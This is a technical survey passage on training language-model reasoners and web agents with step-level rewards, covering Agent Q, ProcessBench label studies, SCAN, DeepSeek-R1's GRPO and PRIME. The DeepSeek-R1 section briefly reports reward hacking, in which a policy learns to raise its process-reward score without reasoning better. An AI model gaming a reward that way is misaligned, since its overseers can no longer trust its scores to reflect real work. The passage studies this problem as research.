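Averages can still lead to the best path under strict conditions. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an action as the chance of success if every later action were random. Suppose that transitions are fixed, the possible paths form a tree and the reward is 0 or 1. This chance is then above 0 whenever the goal is still reachable, so an agent that always takes the highest-value action stays on paths that lead to the goal.

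Choosing actions by their average outcome works on long tasks only if the value estimates are extremely accurate. If each screen has five possible actions and only one eight-action sequence succeeds, the correct first action has an average value of 1 in 78,125 when later actions are chosen at random, and the other first actions have a value of 0. Using the maximum outcome instead of the average would give the correct action a value of 1.

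### Agent Q: outcomes mixed with the model's own critique

In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) ran their search on a live website, OpenTable, where their agent books restaurant tables for a given date, time and number of guests. A booking takes 13.9 steps on average, about twice the 6.8 in their version of WebShop.

For each page, the policy proposes several actions. The same language model then acts as a critic and ranks them by choosing the most useful action, removing it from the list and choosing again. The search averages final outcomes of 0 and 1 in the usual way, and the value for training combines the two:

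Q(s,a) = α × Q_tree(s,a) + (1 − α) × Q_critic(s,a)

Putta and colleagues form a preference pair from two actions on the same page when their values differ by more than a threshold, then use the pairs to train the policy itself with DPO. Zhai and colleagues instead leave the agent unchanged and train a separate Q model.

The critic helps when outcomes are scarce. If two actions have each failed once, both have a Q_tree of 0, but the critic's ranking can still separate them. However, like the self-evaluations that Xie and colleagues added to outcomes, the ranking can outweigh good evidence. Suppose α is 0.5 and the critic's scores run from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. An action with a success rate of 0.25 that the critic ranks first gets a combined value of 0.625, while an action with a success rate of 0.75 that it ranks last gets 0.375.

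A live booking site also has no reference answers to check the agent against, so Putta and colleagues used GPT-4V, a model that can read images, to judge from the final page and the list of actions whether the agent had entered the right details and completed the reservation. They chose it over Llama-3-70B because its judgements agreed better with people's. The table gives the percentage of successful bookings.

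| Training of Llama-3-70B | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | – |
| Fine-tuning on 600 successful attempts | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| Then DPO on pairs of complete attempts | 71.8 | – |
| Or DPO on step pairs, outcomes only | 75.2 | – |
| Or DPO on step pairs, outcomes and critic (Agent Q) | 81.7 | 95.4 |

The success rate rose from 18.6 to 81.7 per cent after a day of data collection. Fine-tuning on successful attempts, which needs no step values, accounts for 48.6 of those 63.1 points. Using step pairs from the tree instead of pairs of complete attempts added 3.4 points. The critic, in which the model evaluates its own actions, added another 6.5, so it contributed more on this task than the step-level outcomes did. Running the search for each new booking added a further 17.1 points for the model fine-tuned on successful attempts and 13.7 for Agent Q.

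On WebShop, step-level training raised the success rate by only 0.9 points over DPO on complete attempts. Putta and colleagues suggest that final outcomes are enough for such short tasks. Search at test time raised the untrained agent's success rate from 28.6 to 48.4 per cent. With search, the trained agent reached 50.5 per cent, about the same as the human average of 50.0.

### AgentPro: labels without a tree

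Papers on agents sometimes call a simpler procedure Monte Carlo tree search. Deng, Fan and colleagues (2025) say in *AgentPro* that tree search produces their labels, but their algorithm has no selection rule or backup. It gives each step a hard label from up to three independent rollouts, as Math-Shepherd does.

A PRM trained on these labels then scores four attempts per task, and the agent trains on the highest-scoring one. After five rounds, Llama-3.1-8B completed 52.7 per cent of WebShop tasks and 40.9 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. The best competing method, a prompting method called Reflexion, completed 40.7 and 34.1 per cent. None of the competing methods trained the agent, and Deng and colleagues did not test an agent trained on attempts chosen by their final reward. The results therefore don't show that the step labels in particular caused the gain.

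Accuracy on HotPotQA was 32 per cent with one rollout per step, 39 with three, 41 with five and 42 with seven or nine. The first increase makes sense, because a step with a success rate of 0.5 is wrongly given a value of zero half the time with one rollout, but only one time in eight with three. Beyond three rollouts, the differences are too small to interpret if the test used the usual 100 questions.

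### Returning to an earlier state

All these searches depend on returning to an earlier state, which is harder for agents than for written reasoning. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which a program can restore only in part. Reading a file or fetching a page changes nothing that needs restoring. Other actions have no exact inverse, but a second action can make up for them, such as cancelling an order and getting a refund. Still other actions have no acceptable remedy.

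WebShop and ALFWorld are simulators, so a failed purchase there has no real consequences. On a real site, a search that compares five ways of completing an order may place five orders. Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes with emails, payments or official filings may be hard to reverse, which limits the sites where Agent Q can safely run. Zhai and colleagues' Q model avoids this problem after training, because the agent carries out only one of its five candidate actions, but collecting the training data still requires an environment where the agent can fail safely.

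The delays and errors from replaying earlier actions add up. Suppose 30 simulations each return to a page seven clicks into a booking, and each click takes two seconds. Replaying those clicks takes seven minutes in total. If each click reproduces its earlier effect 98 per cent of the time, a sequence of ten works as before only 82 per cent of the time. When a replay fails, the search credits later results to the wrong state.

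*WebOperator* reduces this risk by repeating the actions in a second browser tab. It compares each page with a saved snapshot and switches to the new tab only if every page matches. Errors in reconstructing a state were still one of the three main causes of failure in Agent Alpha.

Software for saving and copying whole environments would help more. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's files, processes and remote services together between tool calls. The system can restore that saved state or copy it into separate branches for different attempts. Local files and processes work on any branch, but a remote service has to support branching itself. A developer can therefore copy a test database for each branch, but usually not someone else's booking system.

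Another option is to search a map of the environment. Qin and colleagues first let an agent explore a phone app and store its screens and the actions that connect them. Tree search then runs on this map, where it can return to an earlier screen without undoing anything in the app, and the agent carries out only the selected plan. With a 3-billion-parameter model for the search and GPT-4o to check the plan, the system completed 52.6 per cent of AndroidWorld's phone tasks, compared with 33.0 per cent for UI-TARS-7B, an agent that chooses each action from the current screen. AppAgentX, which uses GPT-4o and also reuses stored actions, completed 62.5 per cent but took 16 seconds per step, while Qin and colleagues' system took 2.8. The map goes out of date when the app changes, and it can't contain facts such as which tables are available tonight.

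Some methods estimate action values without restoring earlier states. *Back to the Definition* (2026) runs eight separate attempts at each WebShop or ALFWorld task and merges identical states. Suppose five attempts reach the same page. Three click product A, and two of those succeed, while the other two click product B and fail. Averaging the outcomes gives A a value of 0.67, B a value of 0 and the page a value of 0.4. This works only where states recur, and two attempts on a live site may never show exactly the same page.

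*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores actions without repeated rollouts. It derives each action's advantage from a policy trained with reinforcement learning and its reference policy, much as Zhai and colleagues' Q model compares a trained model with its reference. The scores can be no better than what the policy learned in training, whereas new rollouts could expose errors in what it learned.

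Even when a program can restore the environment perfectly, each simulation uses more resources than it does in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues' searches try 150 actions per task at their limit of 30 iterations, not counting rollouts. For all 1,824 WebShop training tasks, that would be about 274,000 actions. A simulator can process these quickly, but on a live site, at two seconds each, they would take 152 hours if run one after another. Tree-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for search agents, reduces tool calls by letting several rollouts share their opening steps.

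Running actions in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of actions. Agent Alpha ran 4.4 times as fast when it tried several actions at once. It still averaged 1,117 seconds per solved task, compared with 313 for Agent S3.

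## The Qwen team's test: rollout values against judgements of correctness

The systems described so far estimate how often a model succeeds after a given step. Several of them then use that estimate to label the step as right or wrong, which is a different matter. Let c be 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, V the model's true success rate after the step, and V̂ the estimate from rollouts. As a measure of correctness, the estimate is off by

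V̂ − c = (V̂ − V) + (V − c)

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. The second term depends on which model writes the rollouts, not on how many there are. But a step's correctness is the same whichever model continues from it.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a flawed solution that can illustrate this bias in both directions. The problem asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces cos 568° to cos 208°, then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. This gives cos 28°, but the right answer is n = 152.

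Suppose a strong model continues from the false identity. Three times in ten, it notices that cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, goes back and finds 152. At least one of eight rollouts will then succeed 94 per cent of the time, which gives the false step a hard label of 1. Suppose also that a weak model continues from the correct reduction to cos 208° but makes the sign error so often that it succeeds only once in fifty attempts. All eight rollouts will then fail 85 per cent of the time, which gives the correct step a hard label of 0. With thousands of rollouts, the soft labels would approach 0.3 for the false step and 0.02 for the correct one.

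In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team published a test of how much this matters for PRMs. In their view, a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct rather than act as a value model.

### Marking the first mistake

The test relies on ProcessBench, which the same team had released a month earlier. Zheng and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and had twelve open-weight models solve them. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared it correct. They stopped at the first mistake because it is often unclear whether valid algebra based on a wrong number counts as correct. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three of at most five annotators agreed, which excluded about 30 per cent of solutions.

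The annotations also revealed a problem with checking only final answers. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5 per cent contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8 per cent on MATH, 32.2 per cent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH. An answer checker counts all these flawed solutions as successes, so on hard problems a rollout can raise the value of a wrong step without correcting it.

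### Three sources of labels

Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways. One used eight rollouts per step and hard labels, as in Math-Shepherd. The other used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge each solution step by step up to the first error, without access to the reference answer. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

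The table gives F1, the ProcessBench score that balances accuracy on solutions with and without errors. The last column shows how often each PRM picked a right answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven other test sets.

| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
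| Human annotators | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Majority vote, no PRM | – | – | – | – | – | 66.2% |

The PRM trained on human labels had the best average F1, with less than a third of the data. Those labels covered only MATH problems, yet its lead over the PRM trained on rollouts was largest on the olympiad sets. The rollout-trained PRM did best on GSM8K, where a competent completer rarely gets the answer wrong after a correct step.

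On OlympiadBench, this PRM reported a mistake in 59 per cent of the flawless solutions, compared with 3 per cent for the PRM trained on the judge's labels and 13 per cent for the one trained on human labels. In flawed solutions, it located the mistake 13 per cent of the time, compared with 25 and 36 per cent for the other two. One would expect such false alarms if the completer often failed after correct steps.

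A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's public data mostly erred the other way, by missing mistakes. On OlympiadBench, it accepted 94 per cent of the flawless solutions but located only 7 per cent of the mistakes. Its average F1 was 28.9.

The rollout and judge labels cover the same solutions, but the human labels cover different ones, which may explain part of their advantage. The comparison between rollouts and the judge is also imperfect, because the judge's labels carry a 72-billion-parameter model's knowledge of mathematics.

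### Why the two tests disagree

The order reverses in the best-of-eight test, but the differences there are small. More than two thirds of the one-point gap between rollout and human labels comes from one test set, Minerva Math. None of the three PRMs beat a majority vote, even though at least one of the eight solutions was right 74.7 per cent of the time.

Best-of-eight selection scores a PRM on whether the solution it picks has the right answer, regardless of the reasoning. Suppose one solution reaches the right answer because two early errors cancel out, while another is sound until a slip in its last line makes the answer wrong. A PRM that penalizes every error may well prefer the second solution and be marked wrong. To pick the first, a PRM that predicts the final outcome only has to detect the slip.

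ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, and Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on these separately. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the wrong step 3.8 per cent of the time, and the one trained on human labels did so 38.2 per cent of the time, averaged over the benchmark's four parts. A low detection rate does little harm in best-of-eight selection, because accepting these solutions is the right choice there.

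Qwen's 72-billion-parameter ORM scored 68.9 per cent on best-of-eight, more than any of the 7-billion-parameter PRMs in the paper, but only 38.9 on ProcessBench. Some PRMs behave much like ORMs. For Math-Shepherd's PRM and three others, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40 per cent of solutions. Since the lowest score largely determines both the minimum and the product of the step scores, these PRMs' overall scores often depended mainly on the final answer.

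The results also depend on how the step scores are combined. The best-of-eight figures in the table come from multiplying them, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. Success rates shouldn't be multiplied, because each already reflects everything written so far. A solution to a hard problem might have values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and finally 1. The last value shows that the answer is right, but the product is only 0.12.

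Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts. With Math-Shepherd's data, this raised the best-of-eight result from 64.3 to 65.4 per cent. The PRM trained on human labels did better with the lowest score, which raised its result from 64.9 to 65.6. These shifts of 1.1 and 0.7 points are about as large as the gaps between the three PRMs in the table, which range from 0.4 to 1.0, so the choice of score could change their best-of-eight ranking. The gaps on ProcessBench are much larger.

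### Consensus filtering

Rollouts and judges tend to make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods. Their *consensus filter* keeps a solution only if both put the first error at the same step, which left about 40 per cent of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on this smaller set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

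Agreement between the two methods is strong evidence that a verdict is right, because independent mistakes rarely coincide. A ten-step solution has eleven possible verdicts, one for each step and one for "no error". Suppose each method independently gives the right verdict 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten wrong ones at random. The two methods then agree on 38 per cent of solutions, and 96 per cent of the shared verdicts are right. Real mistakes are less independent, since two Qwen models probably share some weaknesses. Agreement is also probably rarer on hard problems, which would shift the filtered training data towards easier ones.

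The team then filtered a larger set of examples from 3 million down to 1.5 million. Its released 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 per cent on best-of-eight, beating both human labels and the majority vote. But voting did slightly better when the solutions came from a 72-billion-parameter model, with 70.2 per cent against the PRM's 69.9. It was also slightly ahead with 64 solutions from the smaller model, at 56.3 against 56.1, on a partly different group of tests.

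### When hard labels work better

The team also used the larger data set to compare hard and soft labels. Before filtering, the choice made little difference. In an earlier trial, for example, both gave an average F1 of 40.2. After filtering, hard labels were clearly better on both tests.

If most of the remaining labels put the first error in the right place, nearly every step labelled as coming before the first error is correct. A soft label of 3/8 for one of these steps then reflects the difficulty of the problem, and training on it teaches the PRM to give correct steps low scores. The hard label for the same step is 1. Before filtering, many steps with a hard label of 1 are wrong, which hides this advantage of hard labels.

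Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one successful rollout before calling a step correct, but results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* finds that positive labels with few successes are the least reliable. The two findings may be compatible, because a step with one success in eight may be either a mistake that the rollout later repaired or a sound step in a hard problem. Relabelling all such steps as wrong fixes the labels on the mistakes but mislabels the sound steps, so leaving them all out of the training data may be safer.

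OmegaPRM's comparison came out the other way, in favour of soft labels. Several things differed:

- Luo and colleagues filtered questions by difficulty but had no judge to filter the labels, so their hard labels probably still contained many repaired mistakes.
- They used the same cross-entropy loss for both kinds of label. The Qwen team used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones.
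- They don't explain how they decided which steps in their test set were correct. If rollouts supplied those labels, the test would have favoured a PRM that predicts success rates.

The two results are therefore compatible. Soft labels preserve useful information about doubtful steps when the data is noisy, and hard labels work better once another method has removed most of the doubtful cases.

### SCAN: matching the completer to the problem

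A stronger completer should give fewer correct steps a 0, but it also reaches the right answer after more of the wrong ones. Ding and colleagues' SCAN paper relates both errors to *self-confidence*, the share of attempts in which the completer solves the whole problem from the start, estimated from 16 attempts per question. Labels that placed the error too early clustered at low self-confidence. Labels that placed it too late were concentrated at high self-confidence for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but were spread more evenly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at maths.

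On ProcessBench, ordinary rollout labels were wrong for 56.2 per cent of solutions with the Llama model and 51.8 per cent with the Qwen model. SCAN reduced these rates to 19.1 and 29.4 per cent without an outside judge. It runs step-by-step rollouts only on wrong solutions to problems that the completer usually solves. For those problems, it treats every step of a solution with a right answer as correct, which saves rollouts but misses any flawed reasoning.

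SCAN also adjusts the labels just before the detected error. A repaired mistake usually lies close to the point where rollouts start to fail, so the two steps before that point get a soft label:

label = min( success rate after the step / self-confidence, 1 )

If the completer solves the problem 80 per cent of the time but succeeds in only two of eight rollouts from a step, the label is 0.25/0.8 = 0.31, whereas an ordinary hard label would be 1. Dividing by the completer's overall success rate, or self-confidence, also makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable.

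A PRM trained on 101,000 examples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter completer scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as one trained on human labels. Adding examples from two larger models raised the score to 59.1. The paper reports this as a 39.2-point improvement, but it measures from 19.9, the score of an untrained model prompted to find errors, so most of the gain can't be attributed to removing noise.

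SCAN's lead over human labels also comes mainly from easier problems. It scored 80.9 on GSM8K, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels, but on OlympiadBench it scored 45.9 to that PRM's 50.7. It reported an error in about half of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions.

Cleaner rollouts and a judge work well together. When Ding and colleagues added a judge, QwQ-32B, to 100,000 ordinary rollout examples, the PRM scored 52.5. It scored 60.8 when they used SCAN's labels instead.

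### Discounting repaired mistakes

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) deal with repairs more directly, by using a language model to check whether each successful rollout corrected the step in question. A rollout that did so counts as a failure for that step. In the cosine example, a rollout that reached 152 by rejecting the false identity would no longer count in the identity's favour.

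Xie and colleagues compared the labels with human judgements on part of PRM800K. Ordinary hard labels were right for 61.0 to 66.5 per cent of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the rollouts. Math-Shepherd had reported a much higher figure, 86 per cent, for its own sample. Labels based on rollouts from the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, were right for 63.1 per cent of steps, compared with 66.5 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion. With rollouts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, checking for repairs raised accuracy from 61.0 to 68.2 per cent, or to 71.0 per cent with a larger judge.

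The second part of the method deals with correct steps that have low labels. After training a PRM, the program compares the PRM's scores with the labels and replaces any label that differs from the score by more than a threshold. If a step has a label of 0 and the PRM gives it 0.9, the new label is 0.9. The program repeats this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The procedure assumes that strong disagreement usually means a bad label, so if the PRM has learned a consistent error, it will write that error into the data.

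On ProcessBench, average F1 rose from 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 after the check for repairs and 57.4 after relabelling. (The accuracies in the paper imply about 47 rather than 44.3.) For example, the PRM trained on ordinary labels gave 89 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime, while the final PRM gave it 36. For a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, the score rose from 40 to 89.

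Best-of-eight accuracy also improved, from 71.5 to 75.9 per cent with solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model, so a PRM can get better at detecting errors without getting worse at choosing answers. But a majority vote reached 75.8 per cent, so the PRM was still only 0.1 percentage points better.

Detailed supervision has remained important for finding errors. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported a very low F1 for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered data, had the best overall score in that comparison, though it was 20 months old by then.

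### When success is the right target

The case for rollout values is that a step's correctness is often the wrong thing to reward. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that step rewards should help a model reach correct final answers, and that a model may need trivial or repetitive steps on the way. It recommends rewarding the advantage, which is how much a step changes the chance of success. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) scores a step by its probability of leading to the right answer, and Li and colleagues define step quality the same way for BetaPRM.

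Suppose a model correctly expands a factorised expression into a long polynomial, but its chance of reaching the right answer falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A PRM that scores correctness would give the step the top score, while training on the step's advantage of −0.4 would make the model less likely to take it. A wrong step that the model reliably notices and repairs barely lowers its chance of success, though it uses extra tokens. VinePPO requires an estimate of how well the current policy will do from each step, which rollouts from that policy provide.

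The case is even stronger for agents, since whether a click or search is correct often depends entirely on its consequences. *AgentPRM* (2025) therefore trains its model to predict an action's expected future success and also considers how much progress the action makes.

Zhang and colleagues accept part of this argument. In one experiment, their 72-billion-parameter PRM chose the best of eight candidates at every step and reached 66.6 per cent. The ORM, choosing among eight finished solutions, reached 66.5. They note that the highest-scoring step may not lead to the right answer, and that value models are better suited to guiding a search.

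Relying on the completer can still cause problems here. A different model may be chosen for the rollouts deliberately, since *Rewarding Progress* argues that progress is best measured under a policy other than the one in training. But a completer that succeeds from any step would give every step an advantage close to 0. Future success is also only as reliable a target as the final check. If right answers often rest on faulty arguments, training on those answers can reinforce the faulty arguments, which matters a great deal when the user needs a valid proof.

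### How far trees inherit the bias

The Qwen team tested independent rollouts, so its figures don't directly measure labels from tree search. But the bias comes from judging a step by later outcomes, which tree search also does. OmegaPRM, for example, tests each prefix the same way the Qwen team did, and its binary search changes only which prefixes it tests.

A search with UCT can make overestimates worse. Suppose that after a wrong step the model rechecks its work 10 per cent of the time, succeeding in 60 per cent of those cases, and otherwise always fails. The policy value is 0.06, and eight independent rollouts would give the step a hard label of 1 about 39 per cent of the time. If a tree contains both continuations, UCT sends most of its simulations through the recheck. With C = √2 and averages fixed at their true values, the wrong step's stored value after 100 simulations would be about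 0.53. Like a stronger completer, a larger search can overestimate wrong steps more, but it also helps with correct steps that are hard to finish, because it has more chances to find a successful continuation.

rStar-Math compares steps that follow the same prefix, but a wrong step that the model can easily repair still gets a higher value than a correct step that it struggles to continue.

The available comparisons suggest that tree search does little to solve this problem. In the test by Jia and colleagues, a Qwen PRM trained on OmegaPRM's labels scored only three points higher on ProcessBench than one trained on Math-Shepherd's, and both scored far below the 56.5 that the Qwen team achieved with human labels. Ding and colleagues chose independent rollouts for SCAN because they found that these gave results comparable to tree search and were much easier to run in parallel.

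## DeepSeek-R1: training on final outcomes without tree search

Every method described so far scores each step. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained without step scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a base model with 671 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Simple programs rewarded each answer for being correct and for following a fixed format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent with a majority vote over 16 answers. rStar-Math, published the same month, reached 53.3 per cent with 64 searched solutions per problem, though with a far smaller model.

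This first model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1 went through further training stages, and the team then fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with it. One with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5 per cent of AIME problems in a single attempt, slightly more than rStar-Math did with its search.

### What the team tried

The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes two unsuccessful early attempts. One was a tree search much like AlphaMath's. The team prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that a program could divide each answer into pieces. MCTS, guided by a pre-trained value model, then searched for answers to the training questions. The team trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process.

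The DeepSeek-R1 team gives three reasons for abandoning tree search. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with each token, so the search space is far larger than in chess. The team capped the expansion of each node, but the search could then get stuck in a local optimum, an answer better than its neighbours in the tree but worse than others outside it. The value model also guided every step, so its errors directly affected the answers, and a fine-grained value model proved hard to train. Without steady improvement in the value model, AlphaGo's training loop did not work here. The team still concluded that search can improve answers at test time when guided by a pre-trained value model.

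The other attempt used PRMs. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A PRM also leads to *reward hacking*, in which the policy learns to score higher without reasoning better, and retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more compute. PRMs were good at ranking finished answers, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were small compared with the extra compute they required.

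The three-paragraph account of the tree search doesn't give the number of simulations, the cap on expansion, the size of the model or any accuracy figures, and no ablation separates the effect of the cap from that of the value model. The model's size could matter a great deal, because early in the project the team worked with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning on those brought no meaningful improvement on AIME either. If the tree search used the same small models, it may have failed for the same reason.

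Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, also reported strong reasoning results in January 2025 without MCTS, value functions or PRMs. They present this as a simpler design rather than the result of a failed experiment, so their paper doesn't independently confirm DeepSeek's report. They argue that a long answer can serve as an implicit search, because the model can try an approach, notice a problem and backtrack within the same text. They also object that assigning credit with a value function would penalize a mistake even if the model later recovers from it.

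This objection is only partly convincing. Suppose a mistake lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, and the model then finds it and raises the chance to 0.9. With accurate step values, the mistake gets an advantage of −0.3 and the recovery gets +0.6. A reward for a correct final answer reinforces both steps. That may help a model that still needs practice at recovering, but it also makes the mistake more likely.

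### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. GRPO has no critic. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same question, a program gives them rewards R₁ to R_G, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

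Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If one of the six wrong answers is the ten-step algebra solution, all ten steps get −0.58, including the six good steps before the dropped minus sign. GRPO then updates the policy much as PPO does, with a limit on the size of each change and a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy.

The team also compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO's λ setting determines how much the advantages depend on the critic. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is R − V(s), so the critic only supplies a baseline. At λ = 0, it is V(s′) − V(s), which depends only on the critic until the answer ends. At the common setting of 0.95, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5 per cent for each token further from the end. A hundred tokens before the end, the weight is 0.6 per cent, so most tokens in a long answer get their credit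 almost entirely from the critic.

PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and nearly matched it at λ = 1, so relying on the critic for detailed credit hurt performance. The team attributes this to long reasoning, in which a model often revises what it has written, making the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer. This is evidence against learned critics of that kind but not against step values in general, since VinePPO improved on PPO by estimating step values from rollouts instead of a critic.

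### Why one reward per answer can be enough

Giving ten steps the same credit is crude, but the errors tend to average out. Leave aside the division by the standard deviation, assume a large group, and let s₀ be the question. Over many answers, the average credit for taking step a in state s is

Q(s,a) − V(s₀) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] + [V(s) − V(s₀)]

The first bracket is the step's true advantage. The second is the same for every step the policy could take in s. It has no effect on average, because the probabilities of those steps add up to 1 and so can't all rise together. In the algebra example, the average credit for dropping the minus sign is −0.45, which is the step's advantage of −0.55 plus the 0.1 gained in earlier steps.

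The main weakness of outcome rewards is therefore noise, and a large training run can average out a lot of it. Suppose a habit of checking signs raises a model's success rate from 50 to 52 per cent. Training needs about 5,000 answers with the check and 5,000 without for the difference to be twice its standard error. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per update, so it produced 10,000 answers in about 20 updates, and the full run lasted 10,400 updates. But averaging works only for habits that recur across many problems, because a choice that matters in just one problem appears in a few dozen answers at most.

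Dividing by the standard deviation introduces some distortion by giving extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. If only one answer in 16 is right, that answer's advantage is 3.87.

### Where GRPO wastes signal

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. With 16 answers per group, this happens 19 per cent of the time when the success rate is 10 or 90 per cent, and 85 per cent of the time when it is 1 or 99 per cent. *VeriGate* (2026) cites this problem as one reason for adding step-level supervision to GRPO. Du and colleagues reduce the waste by sampling problems more often if the model tends to fail them.

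Step values could provide some signal even when every answer in a GRPO group fails. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts from the start, but once in 10 after a good opening. Eight rollouts from that opening have a 57 per cent chance of at least one success. GRPO samples only from the start, so it can't distinguish the good opening from the others unless a complete answer succeeds.

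Long answers make the problem worse because a reward of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit of information, however many tokens the answer contains. Later in training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer.

### Implicit process rewards

GRPO can use step rewards where they exist. In its process version, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) sets out. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, derive such rewards from final outcomes, with no extra rollouts. Their method, PRIME, trains a second language model π_φ alongside the policy and gives each token y_t the reward

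r_t = β log( π_φ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text) )

where π_ref is a reference model and β is 0.05. This is the same kind of ratio that Zhai and colleagues used to score agents' actions. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole answer, and training raises that score for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this type of PRM, found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement.

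These rewards don't estimate the same quantity as rollouts. According to a derivation that Cui and colleagues cite, the implied value of a prefix is β log E[e^(score/β)], where the average is over the reference model's continuations. If right answers score exactly 1 point more than wrong ones, the reward for a step is then approximately

β × ln( success rate after the step / success rate before it )

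The dropped minus sign, which cuts the success rate from 0.6 to 0.05, would get a reward of 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.6) = −0.12. A fall from 0.06 to 0.005 would get the same reward, although its true advantage is a tenth as large. The success rates are also the reference model's, and the current policy's may differ.

Even this describes only the ideal case. Training checks only the total score, so lowering the score of step 2 fits a wrong answer just as well as lowering the score of step 7 by the same amount. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies this mismatch between training on whole answers and scoring prefixes. The model can learn how to divide the score correctly among steps only by comparing many answers with similar steps. Unlike rollout estimates, PRIME's rewards have no sampling noise once π_φ is fixed, but they can have a bias that more samples from the same state would not reveal.

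PRIME adds two advantages, one from the final reward and one from the sum of all later token rewards, minus a baseline. In the algebra solution, the penalty for step 7 would therefore lower the advantage of every token up to the end of that step, but not of the tokens after it. This assigns credit more precisely than GRPO but less precisely than VinePPO's step advantages.

Cui and colleagues added PRIME to four reinforcement learning algorithms, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 updates. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the other answers in its group, and REINFORCE uses the reward without a baseline.

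| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |

The gain with GRPO was just 1.7 points, and accuracy fell on two of the seven benchmarks. With RLOO, PRIME reached the same training reward in 40 per cent of the updates. Each update took 28 per cent longer, so it took about half the time overall.

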